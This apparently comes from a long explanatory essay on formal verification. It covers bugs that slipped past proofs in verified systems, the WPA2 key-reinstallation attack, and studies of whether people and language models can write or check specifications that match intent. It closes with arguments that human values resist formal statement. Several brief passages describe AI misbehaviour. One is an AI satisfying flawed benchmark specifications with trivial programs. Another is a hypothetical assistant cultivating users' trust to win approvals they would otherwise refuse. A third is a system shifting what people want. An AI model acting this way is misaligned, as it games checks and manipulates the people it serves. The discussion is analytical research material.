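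IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. A client that gets no reply has to send its request again, and networks sometimes deliver a packet twice. If the server acts on both copies, a request to add 1 to a counter adds 2. IronFleet's server discarded duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification.

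The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They had set out to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the copies together behave like a single server handling one request at a time, and they didn't understand it to include exactly-once execution. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect exactly-once execution. The two groups disagreed about what linearizability guarantees, even though both were experts and the term has a published definition.

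The other specification bug was in a sample photo-sharing program for Chapar. A user who sees a post announcing a new photo should also be able to see the photo. The program's built-in check tested for the post, which the program had already found, instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

Most bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server crashed when it received only part of a request. It also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. One failure occurred in code generated from the verified part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind,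 a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The tool bugs were simple, but the worst of them could have made a proof worthless. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed a later one reporting that the prover had crashed. The release also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. The build tool then reported every program as verified, including programs that asserted something false. None of the tool bugs was in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning.

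Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The comparison is loose, because the unverified systems had far more features and users, but verification is a plausible explanation for the difference. A verified component can break a proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tool contains a second mistake that hides it.

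### The WPA2 handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that no outsider learns the key and that each side is really talking to the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on this handshake that violates neither property.

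The phone starts using the key, or "installs" it, when the third message arrives. If the access point gets no confirmation, it sends the third message again. An attacker can block the confirmation, and many devices then installed the same key a second time and reset their packet counter to its starting value. The key and the counter together determine a string of bits, K, which the device combines with each packet by the operation ⊕ (exclusive or). If the device encrypts two packets P₁ and P₂ with the same K, an eavesdropper can compute

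(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

and anyone who can guess one packet can then read the other without ever learning the key.

The 2005 proof covered agreement on the key but not its installation. It left out the property that a device never encrypts two packets with the same key and counter value. People wanted a private connection, which requires more than a secret key.

### How the errors divide, and what the proofs removed

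Yang and colleagues found eight bugs in CompCert, excluding crashes, and Fonseca and colleagues found 16 in the distributed systems. Of these 24 bugs, two came from wrong properties, three from faulty tools and 19 from wrong environment models. This count treats unverified code as part of the environment, because the verified part relies on it just as it relies on the hardware. The leak in seL4 also came from a wrong environment model, and the WPA2 proof had a wrong, or at least incomplete, property.

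Wrong properties are probably more common than two in 24. Both teams relied heavily on tests that make a program crash or give a wrong output, and neither of the two specification bugs had either effect. A missing clause is also counted as a bug only if someone notices that it is missing. These projects had unusually good material to start from, such as the C standard and published definitions of how copies of data should behave. Nobody has a comparable document for human values, so we shouldn't expect so few specification errors there.

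Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018 they found that Google listed more than 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's own website explains why the proofs don't guarantee this. Experts also find the assumptions hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

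Some assumptions are false in ways that nobody considered when writing the model. Models of memory usually assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a row-hammer attack a program flips bits in cells that it never writes to. In January 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre attack, which exploits the way processors run ahead of a program. If the program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it, the processor may read first and leave traces in its cache, even if the check fails. A valid proof from 2017 about the contents of the cache could therefore be wrong about real chips.

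Proofs can also affect how systems are designed and used. seL4's confidentiality theorem holds only if the kernel doesn't pass on interrupts, the signals devices send to report events, so drivers have to keep checking their devices. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for setting up encrypted connections, so that they could analyse the protocol by standard methods. Murray and van Oorschot point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the proof possible. They add that nobody knows how to measure how many changes made for proofs also stop attacks.

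However, testers and users have found no violation of the proved properties in seL4's verified C code, CompCert's verified stages or the three systems' protocols. Ordinary software regularly fails in these parts. Murray and van Oorschot, like Smith, also value proofs as a way to explore a system and find its flaws. Once a proof is finished, the remaining doubt is mostly about its assumptions.

After Lyons found a piece of processor state that the kernel failed to clear, Murray's colleagues looked for others by proving a confidentiality property about a much more detailed model of the ARM processor, which other researchers had already tested against actual chips. The proof made them more confident that they had missed no other state in that model, although the model still didn't cover timing.

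## How a specification is checked against what people meant

Researchers can test a model of a processor against actual chips, but nobody can test a specification against an intent in the same way, because the intent is in somebody's head. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". (An oracle here is anything that reliably gives the right answer.)

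Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research is worried about AI systems that write code faster than people can review it. One of his examples is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with only the numbers that appear once. A typical AI model writes code for the first reading without asking which one the user meant. A formal specification would state one reading unambiguously, but it might be the wrong one, and only the user can tell.

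*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap using two sets. Let U be the set of programs that the user would accept, and let P(s) be the set of programs that satisfy a specification s. A verifier can often determine whether a program is in P(s), but no tool can test whether it is in U. If a user asks for a program to "create a file at /some/path", s may not specify the file's owner. P(s) then contains everything in U, plus programs that give the file to the wrong owner, and the verifier accepts those too.

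### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri judges a specification by two properties. It is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. In terms of the two sets, soundness means that P(s) contains all of U, and completeness means that it contains nothing else. (Agarwal's trilemma used "soundness" for a property of a verifier, which is a different matter.)

Since nobody can list U, he estimates both properties from tests. Each test is a pair (i, o) of an input i and a correct output o.

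- To estimate soundness, check whether the specification accepts every pair (i, o).
- To estimate completeness, replace each o with an altered output o′, and count the share of altered pairs (i, o′) that the specification rejects.

Neither step needs a program, so engineers can check a specification before anyone has written code for it.

He applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The function should return the common elements of two lists, a and b. The specification has two clauses:

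1. Every element of the result appears in both a and b.
2. No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". If a is 1, 2, 3 and b is 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and the specification accepts it. Of four altered results, the specification rejects 2, 3, 4 (because 4 isn't in a) and 2, 3, 3 (because 3 appears twice), but it accepts 2 alone and the empty list, so its completeness on these four is one half. An empty list satisfies both clauses for any inputs, just as it satisfied the first attempt at specifying a sorting routine.

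Replacing "if" with "if and only if" repairs the first clause, which then requires an element to appear in the result exactly when it appears in both lists. With this change, the specification rejects all four altered results. In the same evaluation, the automatic measures exposed five faulty specifications that human reviewers had missed, three of them mislabelled and two made inconsistent by copying mistakes.

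These measures depend on the quality of the tests. A specification that accepts a handful of correct outputs may still reject one that nobody tried, and altered outputs are useful only if they resemble mistakes that people or AI systems make. An altered output may also be acceptable. For example, the repaired specification accepts 3, 2 as well as 2, 3, which is right unless the user cares about order, in which case a clause is missing. Lahiri allows for several valid outputs by measuring completeness as the fraction of altered outputs rejected, instead of requiring the specification to reject them all, but the fraction doesn't show which of the accepted alterations matter.

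He also points out that even the expected output of a single test formalises a small piece of intent. Somebody who has misunderstood the request will write tests that confirm the misunderstanding.

### Questions about examples

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, checks programs against tests that the user has approved. An AI model first writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request. TiCoder then selects tests that some candidates pass and others fail, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each. TiCoder eliminates the candidates that fail an approved test.

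For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might approve a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], then reject one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. By rejecting the second test, the user establishes that each shared element should appear only once. This is the second clause of the Dafny specification, which the user never has to read or write.

Lahiri reports a small study of TiCoder in which 15 professional developers evaluated AI-written code correctly 40 percent of the time without the tool and 84 percent with it. They also found the work less demanding with it. The tasks came from benchmarks, so the right answers were presumably fixed in advance, and the developers had to recognise somebody else's intent instead of working out their own. TiCoder also depends on differences among the candidate programs. If they all reflect the same misreading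 of the request, the user never sees a test that would expose the mistake.

The same idea works for behaviour over time. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and a program searches for a formula that agrees with all the labels. When two formulas both fit the labels, the program generates a run on which they differ and asks the user to label it.

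In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. To tell them apart, the program generates a run with two pickups and then a delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the first formula. The search takes 16 labels, or 20 if the user doesn't start with a hint in ordinary language.

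Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found every target with an average of fewer than seven labels beyond an initial ten, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. But the "user" in these tests was a simulation that already had the target formula. The method also needs a fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary contains only "pickup" and "deliver", no run can show the robot dropping a vase on the way, so the user can't object to it.

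Councilman and colleagues instead ask the user to confirm a specification directly. Their system, Astrogator, verifies programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely, against a formal query that looks much like English. On 21 tasks, it verified correct programs in 83 percent of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92 percent. These figures describe the verifier, but the guarantee to the user also depends on whether people can recognize a wrong query when they read it.

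### Whether people can read formal specifications

Experiments with linear temporal logic (LTL) give some reason for doubt. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) describe a research talk on robot planning that made a mistake when introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the language, noticed it. The incident led them to study students on an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. They asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula.

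People made errors in all three tasks, most often in writing formulas from English. For "x holds after one or more steps", a correct formula is X(F(x)), which reads "next, eventually x". F(x) alone also allows a sequence in which x holds now and never again. A verifier can check a system against either formula, so it would not detect this mistake.

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, studied validation itself. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits. In a simple game on a grid, a blue agent had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never moved. Participants saw the starting position and a specification of the blue agent's movements, and chose one of three answers:

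- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it and loses.

Sixty-two adults each judged whether 30 specifications were valid, and on average got 13.6 right, or 45 percent (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants did well on valid specifications and badly on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This is a bad habit for a validator, because validation is supposed to find plans that satisfy the specification and still lose.

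Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, English text or decision trees, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants liked the English best. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News that the results were bad news for researchers who claim that formal methods make systems interpretable. His team had also reviewed 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claims on people.

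In a later study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), the laboratory tried to help participants by limiting their answers to "valid" or "invalid" and requiring some of them to draw example plans first. These participants had to draw three plans that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". Some of them also had software that checked whether each plan satisfied the specification.

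Fifty-five adults took part. Their overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The control group scored 62 percent, those who drew plans without feedback 66 percent, and those who drew them with feedback 67 percent. These differences were not statistically significant.

Both studies mostly tested newcomers after brief training, on a game they hadn't designed, so they don't show how well an engineer validates a familiar system. For this reason, Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots. But the tests may also have been easier than real validation, because "win the game" is a much clearer intent than "do the task safely".

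Better tools may help more than asking people to draw plans. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples of behaviour that a formula allows. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, used it to find and fix places where their own formulas differed from what they had meant. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people in which breaking a specification into levels made answers faster and more accurate. However, the researchers excluded low-accuracy responses, so the survey is little evidence about the people who most need help.

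People probably find it easier to judge one example than to judge everything a formula allows. The developers in TiCoder's study judged single outputs. Greenman's participants, who judged single sequences, were right more often than Siu's, who judged whole formulas. That comparison is rough, because Greenman's participants also had more training and only two answers to choose from.

### Specifications written by AI models

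AI models can now write both specifications and proofs, but success at one is easy to mistake for success at the other. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured proving by giving models a formal specification and asking for a program with a proof that it satisfied the specification. The success rates were 82.2 percent in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 26.8 percent in Lean (a proof assistant). The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. But even a score of 100 percent would not show whether models can state what a user wants, because the specifications came with the tasks.

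Proving suits AI models because a checker rejects every bad proof, so a model can keep trying. A model that writes a specification gets no such correction. If it also sees the program, it may even get encouragement for a mistake. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller. There are three specifications that a model might write:

- "The result is at least as large as both inputs" is faithful to the request, and verification fails, as it should.
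- "The result is one of the two inputs" is true but too weak, so the faulty program passes.
- "The result is no larger than either input" describes the faulty program, which passes again.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, call the second kind "weak" and the third kind "misled". They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro, a problem in ordinary language and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. To classify each specification the models wrote, the researchers ran the program on up to 40 test cases and recorded which right and wrong results the specification accepted. This measures Lahiri's two properties using the program's real mistakes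 instead of invented ones.

Both weak and misled specifications could let faulty programs pass, and more elaborate prompting didn't fully solve the problem. When the program was correct, also giving the model the problem statement didn't raise the share of specifications that passed. A high pass rate may therefore show only that models are good at describing the code they are given.

Wang and colleagues also compared this approach with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons through the program in ordinary language and then gives a verdict. HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement, perhaps partly because the formal method counted every failed verification as "incorrect", even when the program was correct and the tool had failed to find a proof.

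In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write Lean specifications for 350 tasks from two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, under four set-ups. Lean accepted between 69 and 96 percent of the attempts, depending on the benchmark and set-up, but this shows only that those specifications were well-formed.

For VERINA, each specification was also tested on examples of right and wrong outputs. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed, 469 failed and 102 gave no usable result. But 357 of the 469 failures involved errors in the testing software, and there wasn't enough evidence to blame the specification for the other 112. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the model misstated the intent.

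Nair and colleagues found a gap in the usual tests by writing some specifications themselves. The task was to take any whole number x and return any whole number y greater than x. Each specification had a precondition, which limits the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. They tested the postconditions on six correct outputs and six incorrect ones, and the preconditions on the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

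| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The specification in the last row gets a perfect score on outputs, but its precondition is never true, so it applies to no input and every program satisfies it. Anyone who tests only the postcondition would miss this.

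### Misstated problems that a machine can solve

The reference specifications in benchmarks can also be wrong. One CLEVER task is to compute the area of a triangle from a side a and a height h. Nair and colleagues print its reference specification, which comes to this:

a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 · result / a = h))

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The condition a = 0 should apply only to the first part, but the brackets make it apply to everything. If a is 2 and h is 3, the condition is false, so any result satisfies the specification, including 999 instead of the correct 3. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the specification for every triangle. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the task in ordinary language, wrote the correct formula, result = a · h / 2, for sides and heights that aren't negative. A scoring system that compares this answer with the reference would count it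 as a mismatch, even though it is correct.

Another CLEVER task is to add x and y. As printed in the same paper, the reference requires that there be some number r such that, if the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. Any program meets this condition, even one that always returns 7, because r can be a number the program doesn't return. The "if" part is then false, which makes the whole condition true. The word "if" should be "and". Nair and colleagues treat the reference as equivalent to the model's correct specification. An automatic search for a proof of this equivalence found nothing, which they called inconclusive, but no such proof exists for the formula as printed.

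An AI system could solve either misstated problem with a one-line program and a valid proof, and Lean would rightly accept both. An informal reader would see that 7 isn't the sum of 2 and 2, but it is much harder to see from the formula that the specification allows that answer.

### Proofs about a larger system

Engineers can catch some of these errors without asking anyone, by proving something about a larger program that uses the component. Suppose a clinic's software calls the common-elements function on a patient's prescriptions and allergy list, and displays a warning if the result isn't empty. The engineers want to prove that it displays a warning whenever a prescribed medicine is on the allergy list.

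With the weak Dafny specification, the proof fails. The specification allows the function to return an empty list even when the lists share a medicine, so nothing guarantees a warning. The engineers discover the missing half of the clause because the larger proof needs it. The specification also doesn't set the order of the result, but the larger proof doesn't need that detail because the warning doesn't depend on order. If the specification required something that the function doesn't do, the function's own proof would fail.

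Once both proofs succeed, nobody has to trust the inner specification, just as nobody has to trust CompCert's intermediate languages. Similarly, if engineers verify a program and its compiler together and state the final theorem about the machine code, nobody has to trust the definition of the programming language. This helps most when the outer property is simpler than the inner ones, because people then have less to review.

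This protects only what the outer theorem covers, and that theorem can also be wrong. If the patient's list contains "penicillin" and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin, the names don't match and no warning appears, even though every proof is still valid. The engineers could add a theorem about a still larger system, stating that no patient receives a drug that would cause an allergic reaction, and trying to prove it would expose the problem with names. But somebody has to think of that theorem and know enough about medicine to see that matching names isn't enough to protect patients.

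### Checks that need a person who can recognise a wrong answer

A computer needs only formulas and programs to determine that a specification is badly formed, that two candidate programs disagree, or that a component's specification is too weak for a given theorem about the whole system. But a person has to recognize that 2 alone is a wrong answer to a request for the common elements of two lists. A person also has to know what was meant in order to write the tests, decide which altered outputs are mistakes, answer TiCoder's questions or choose the outermost theorem.

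These methods work for small programs because recognising a wrong answer is easier than writing a specification. But they depend heavily on users' answers. Roy and Huang prove that their method finds the intended formula if every label is correct. A mistaken label permanently eliminates that formula, because the program keeps only formulas that agree with every label. If the program uses a hint just to decide which formulas to try first, a mistake in the hint only slows the search. A user can easily reject a run in which the robot picks up a second object too early, but a run whose effects take years to appear is harder to label correctly. If two users label the same run differently, no formula can agree with both.

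## Why human values have no agreed formal statement

Checking a specification requires someone who can recognise a wrong answer, and sometimes nobody can. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by the software verification company Galois, describes an engineer asking a client whether a specification should allow some behaviour. The client has never thought about that situation, or about the other behaviour that the engineer says would then have to be allowed too.

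The article distinguishes difficult problems from merely expensive ones. With enough money, people could verify GCC, because the CompCert project has shown how to verify a compiler. No amount of money would currently buy a verified web browser, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is. Human values seem much more like the browser for several reasons, but some of those reasons show only that a formal statement would be long or disputed.

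### Five traits of useful specifications

According to Galois, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five traits:

- Mathematically clean: they use a fairly small set of simple mathematical notions.
- Easy to reason about: people or tools can use them to understand the system.
- Encapsulated: the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Broadly agreed upon: designers and users accept that the system should match the specification.
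- Stable under change: the specification stays much the same when the system evolves.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description well, and they are also the main successes of formal verification.

The PDF document format looked like another good candidate for formalisation because it has a well-maintained standard, many implementations and a huge supply of examples. In a project for DARPA, the American military research agency, Galois spent several years trying to formalise it with the PDF Association. Users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Two readers can therefore interpret the same file differently. Some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but the engineers couldn't classify most files as either. Their finished specification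 didn't match what existing readers do or settle what they should do.

Galois concludes that a precise and coherent specification of PDF seems impossible today. Anyone can write a precise rule that accepts some files and rejects the rest, but nobody could write one that the makers and users of PDF readers would accept as right. Similarly, "Maximise the total number of human heartbeats" is easy to formalise, but almost nobody would accept it as a statement of human values.

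Human values fall short on all five traits. Nobody has found a small set of notions that generates them. A statement long enough to cover them would be very hard to reason about, given how often people misjudged specifications for a simple flag game. Values also have no clear boundary. A compiler's specification concerns its source code input and machine code output, but people care about strangers they will never meet. People also disagree about punishment, abortion and how much they owe those strangers, and many of their views change within a lifetime.

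The lack of an agreed formal statement of human values is evidence that writing one is difficult, but it doesn't prove that nobody ever will. Galois notes that even compilers and kernels are easy to specify only because people spent half a century working on the tools.

### What a definition of alignment takes for granted

Decision theorists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Let U_H be the utility function of a human H, and U_A that of an AI system A. A natural definition then counts A as aligned with H if, for all options x and y,

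U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

If H likes y at least as much as x, A must too. The definition compares only rankings, so A's numbers don't have to equal H's.

An AI system that gives every option the value 0 satisfies the definition as written, because 0 ≤ 0 is always true. It therefore counts as aligned with everybody, even though it is indifferent between curing a patient and poisoning one. Replacing both "≤" signs with "<" fixes this. A must then strictly prefer y whenever H does, and may prefer either option when H is indifferent.

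The repaired version still takes U_H as given, but nobody has this formal statement of values. The definition also assumes that H has a single, stable utility function and that H and A describe the options in the same terms.

### Complexity, and humans as a legacy system

People want health, company, privacy, novelty, fairness and many other things, and there is no obvious reason why these should all follow from one short principle. Short proposals tend to rely on a single word that is just as hard to define. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes a 2002 suggestion to program a superintelligent AI to maximise human happiness, which prompted the question of how the program would measure its success.

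*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also makes the stronger claim that specifying a complete utility function is impossible, because no physical computer could map and evaluate every possibility. This is a good argument against a table with one entry per possibility, but a rule can cover cases that nobody lists. Two clauses are enough to specify sorting for infinitely many lists, and the rules of chess determine the result of every finished game, although no computer could go through them all. The argument works only if human values follow no pattern at all. Complexity makes a formal statement long, which is a serious practical problem, but it does not make one impossible.

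In principle, some finite description covers every verdict a particular person could give, because a brain is finite. But it would describe what that person would say, including mistakes made when tired or misinformed, and no one could check it by reading.

Verification engineers worry about the complexity of legacy systems, old software that other things depend on and that nobody designed with proofs in mind. Human beings are an extreme case, since evolution did not select for values that a computer could read. A complex specification also complicates the program, which has to deal with every concern in the specification, and the proof, which has to deal with both the program and the specification. If any two concerns can interact, 20 concerns give 190 pairs to consider and 1,000 give 499,500.

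Engineers can sometimes remove a complicated specification by proving something about a larger system. Similarly, an AI system might satisfy a simple top-level property and build its model of people as an internal detail that nobody has to trust. This works only if people can judge the top-level property more easily than the specification it replaces, and for human values nobody has such a property that others accept. If somebody proposed one that didn't mention people, others would reasonably ask why it is good for people, and a convincing answer would have to describe what people want.

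### Vagueness and context

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Most people would call a broken leg a harm, but they may hesitate over a stubbed toe or a moment of embarrassment. A formal definition of "harmful" has to give an answer in every case. Laws often do this. For example, many countries let people vote from the age of 18, which replaces the vague idea of being mature enough with an exact age. The rule works even though people don't mature overnight. So vagueness doesn't rule out a formal statement, but somebody has to decide where to draw the line, and other lines would be just as defensible.

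The word "values" is vague too. A 2025 review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, found that researchers use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets for alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analyses 94 papers, finds that the field has barely examined what human values are or whose values should count. The choice of target matters because a formal statement of one can be a poor statement of another. When a smoker asks for cigarettes, the instruction and the immediate preference are for cigarettes, but the smoker's interest is in better health, and the smoker may also value the freedom to choose badly.

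Context causes a different problem, because even a word with a precise meaning can apply in one situation and not in another. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, gives the example of chemotherapy, which may be beneficial when doctors hope to cure a patient and harmful when the patient is dying. A simple formal remedy is to replace the function harmful(s), where s is the state, with harmful(s, c), where c is the context.

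The hard part is deciding what c must contain. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. This seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same knowledge could then help someone make a weapon. Whether the help was acceptable depends on facts that nobody knew, or that didn't yet exist, when the system gave it.

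A specification can avoid this by judging actions only on what was knowable at the time, as courts do in negligence cases. Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance. Otherwise, an AI system that had invented the transformer in 2000 could turn out to have been misaligned all along because of what other people later did with the design. But harms nobody could have foreseen then no longer count against the system, even though people would still have wanted to avoid them.

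### Conflict within and between people

Using a utility function assumes that any two options can be ranked as better, worse or equal. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) attacks this assumption with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure.

A small improvement shows why "equal" doesn't cover such cases. Suppose somebody can't decide between a career as a judge and one as a musician. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year for the musician would settle the matter, because

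U(judge) = U(musician) < U(musician with $100 more)

Most people who think neither of two careers is better, but don't think they are equal either, would stay undecided. No utility function can represent these preferences.

Combining the preferences of several people is harder still, even if each of them has a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three policies:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
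|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Three people can rank options A, B and C so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function that followed the majority would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Other ways of combining rankings avoid this cycle but give up some other reasonable requirement. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used such results to argue that no single objective can satisfy everything people reasonably ask of it.

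These arguments count against U_H but not against formal statements in general, since a partial order is also formal and can leave two options unranked. Spizzirri grants this but objects that the system still has to act, so it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person each time. This objection seems too strict. seL4's abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, and nobody regards this as a failure. Similarly, if a person's values really leave two options unranked, a system that picks either one doesn't violate those values.

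If Ann and Ben each think the other's favourite policy is wrong, engineers might write an accurate formal statement of each person's values, but Ann and Ben would not both accept either statement or any other. Some philosophers propose aligning AI systems with principles that a fair process produces. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but points out that somebody then has to define a fair process.

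### Change over time

If values change, anyone who states them formally must choose which time's values to use. A specification that refers to what people want today also preserves today's mistakes. Großmann mentions attitudes to gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago and that many people now reject. A specification that refers to what people will want later has a worse problem, because the system can satisfy it by changing what they want. Großmann calls this "performative target shift".

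New technology can also separate things that a single concept used to cover. Spizzirri describes an AI assistant that must get consent before it does anything important. The engineers who wrote this rule defined "consent" as explicit approval, which was adequate because explicit approval and free choice usually occurred together. Later the assistant becomes part of its users' lives and cultivates their trust, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The specification now has to distinguish explicit approval from free choice, a difference the engineers had no reason to consider when they wrote it.

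### The pointers problem

All these arguments concern what a statement of values would contain. In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth asks instead what the terms in that statement would refer to.

One idealised model treats a person as having a world model with variables X₁, …, Xₙ and choosing the action that maximises the expected value of u(X₁, …, Xₙ), where u is the person's utility function. A few of the variables describe what the person observes, such as the light that reaches the eyes. Most are latent, meaning that the person infers them, and these include trees, cars and other people's feelings.

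People's values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the friend's actual state, not just about seeing a smile, which could be a grimace, or about their own estimate of the friend's happiness. They would object to an AI system that only made the friend look happy. But "the friend's happiness" is a variable in the person's world model, and there may be nothing in the world that corresponds to it exactly. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants actual ghosts to be happy, and an AI system has no way to arrange that.

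An AI system that tries to help a person using that person's world model therefore inherits their mistakes about how things work, but a better model may not contain the variables that u depends on.

Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In a few others the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because those choices depend only on their estimates of the world, and only on things they can affect. Someone may care about the happiness of people they will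 never influence, and their choices won't reveal that.

Zave and Jackson's designations do a similar job for ordinary software, using an English description to connect a term such as "waits(x)" to vehicles behind a white line. This works because the engineers can go to the junction and point at the vehicles and the line. Wentworth's problem arises when the people who give the description are wrong about what exists, or when the AI system divides up the world differently. Adding clauses to the description doesn't help, because the words in them have the same problem.

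The problem isn't hopeless, because many things that people value may be real patterns in the world, like trees, rather than things that don't exist, like ghosts. Wentworth notes that "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that even an alien could discover that examining one tree tells you something about the next. In a comment under the post, another researcher adds that people regularly find out that something they valued doesn't exist, and adjust. An AI system could try to learn how people would want it to handle such cases, but its designers would then be specifying a way to find out people's values instead of writing the values down.

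### Young's theorem about harm

Young claims to prove that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system "where harm is defined external to its specifications". The argument uses information theory. Pick a state of the world at random, and let O be the true answer to whether it is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain that answer is: 1 bit if half of all states are harmful, and 0 if all or none of them are. Let I stand for the information in the specification, which one can read as its verdict on the state. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of the uncertainty the verdict removes. A perfect specification would remove all of it. Young's theorem is that this never happens:

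I(O;I) < H(O)

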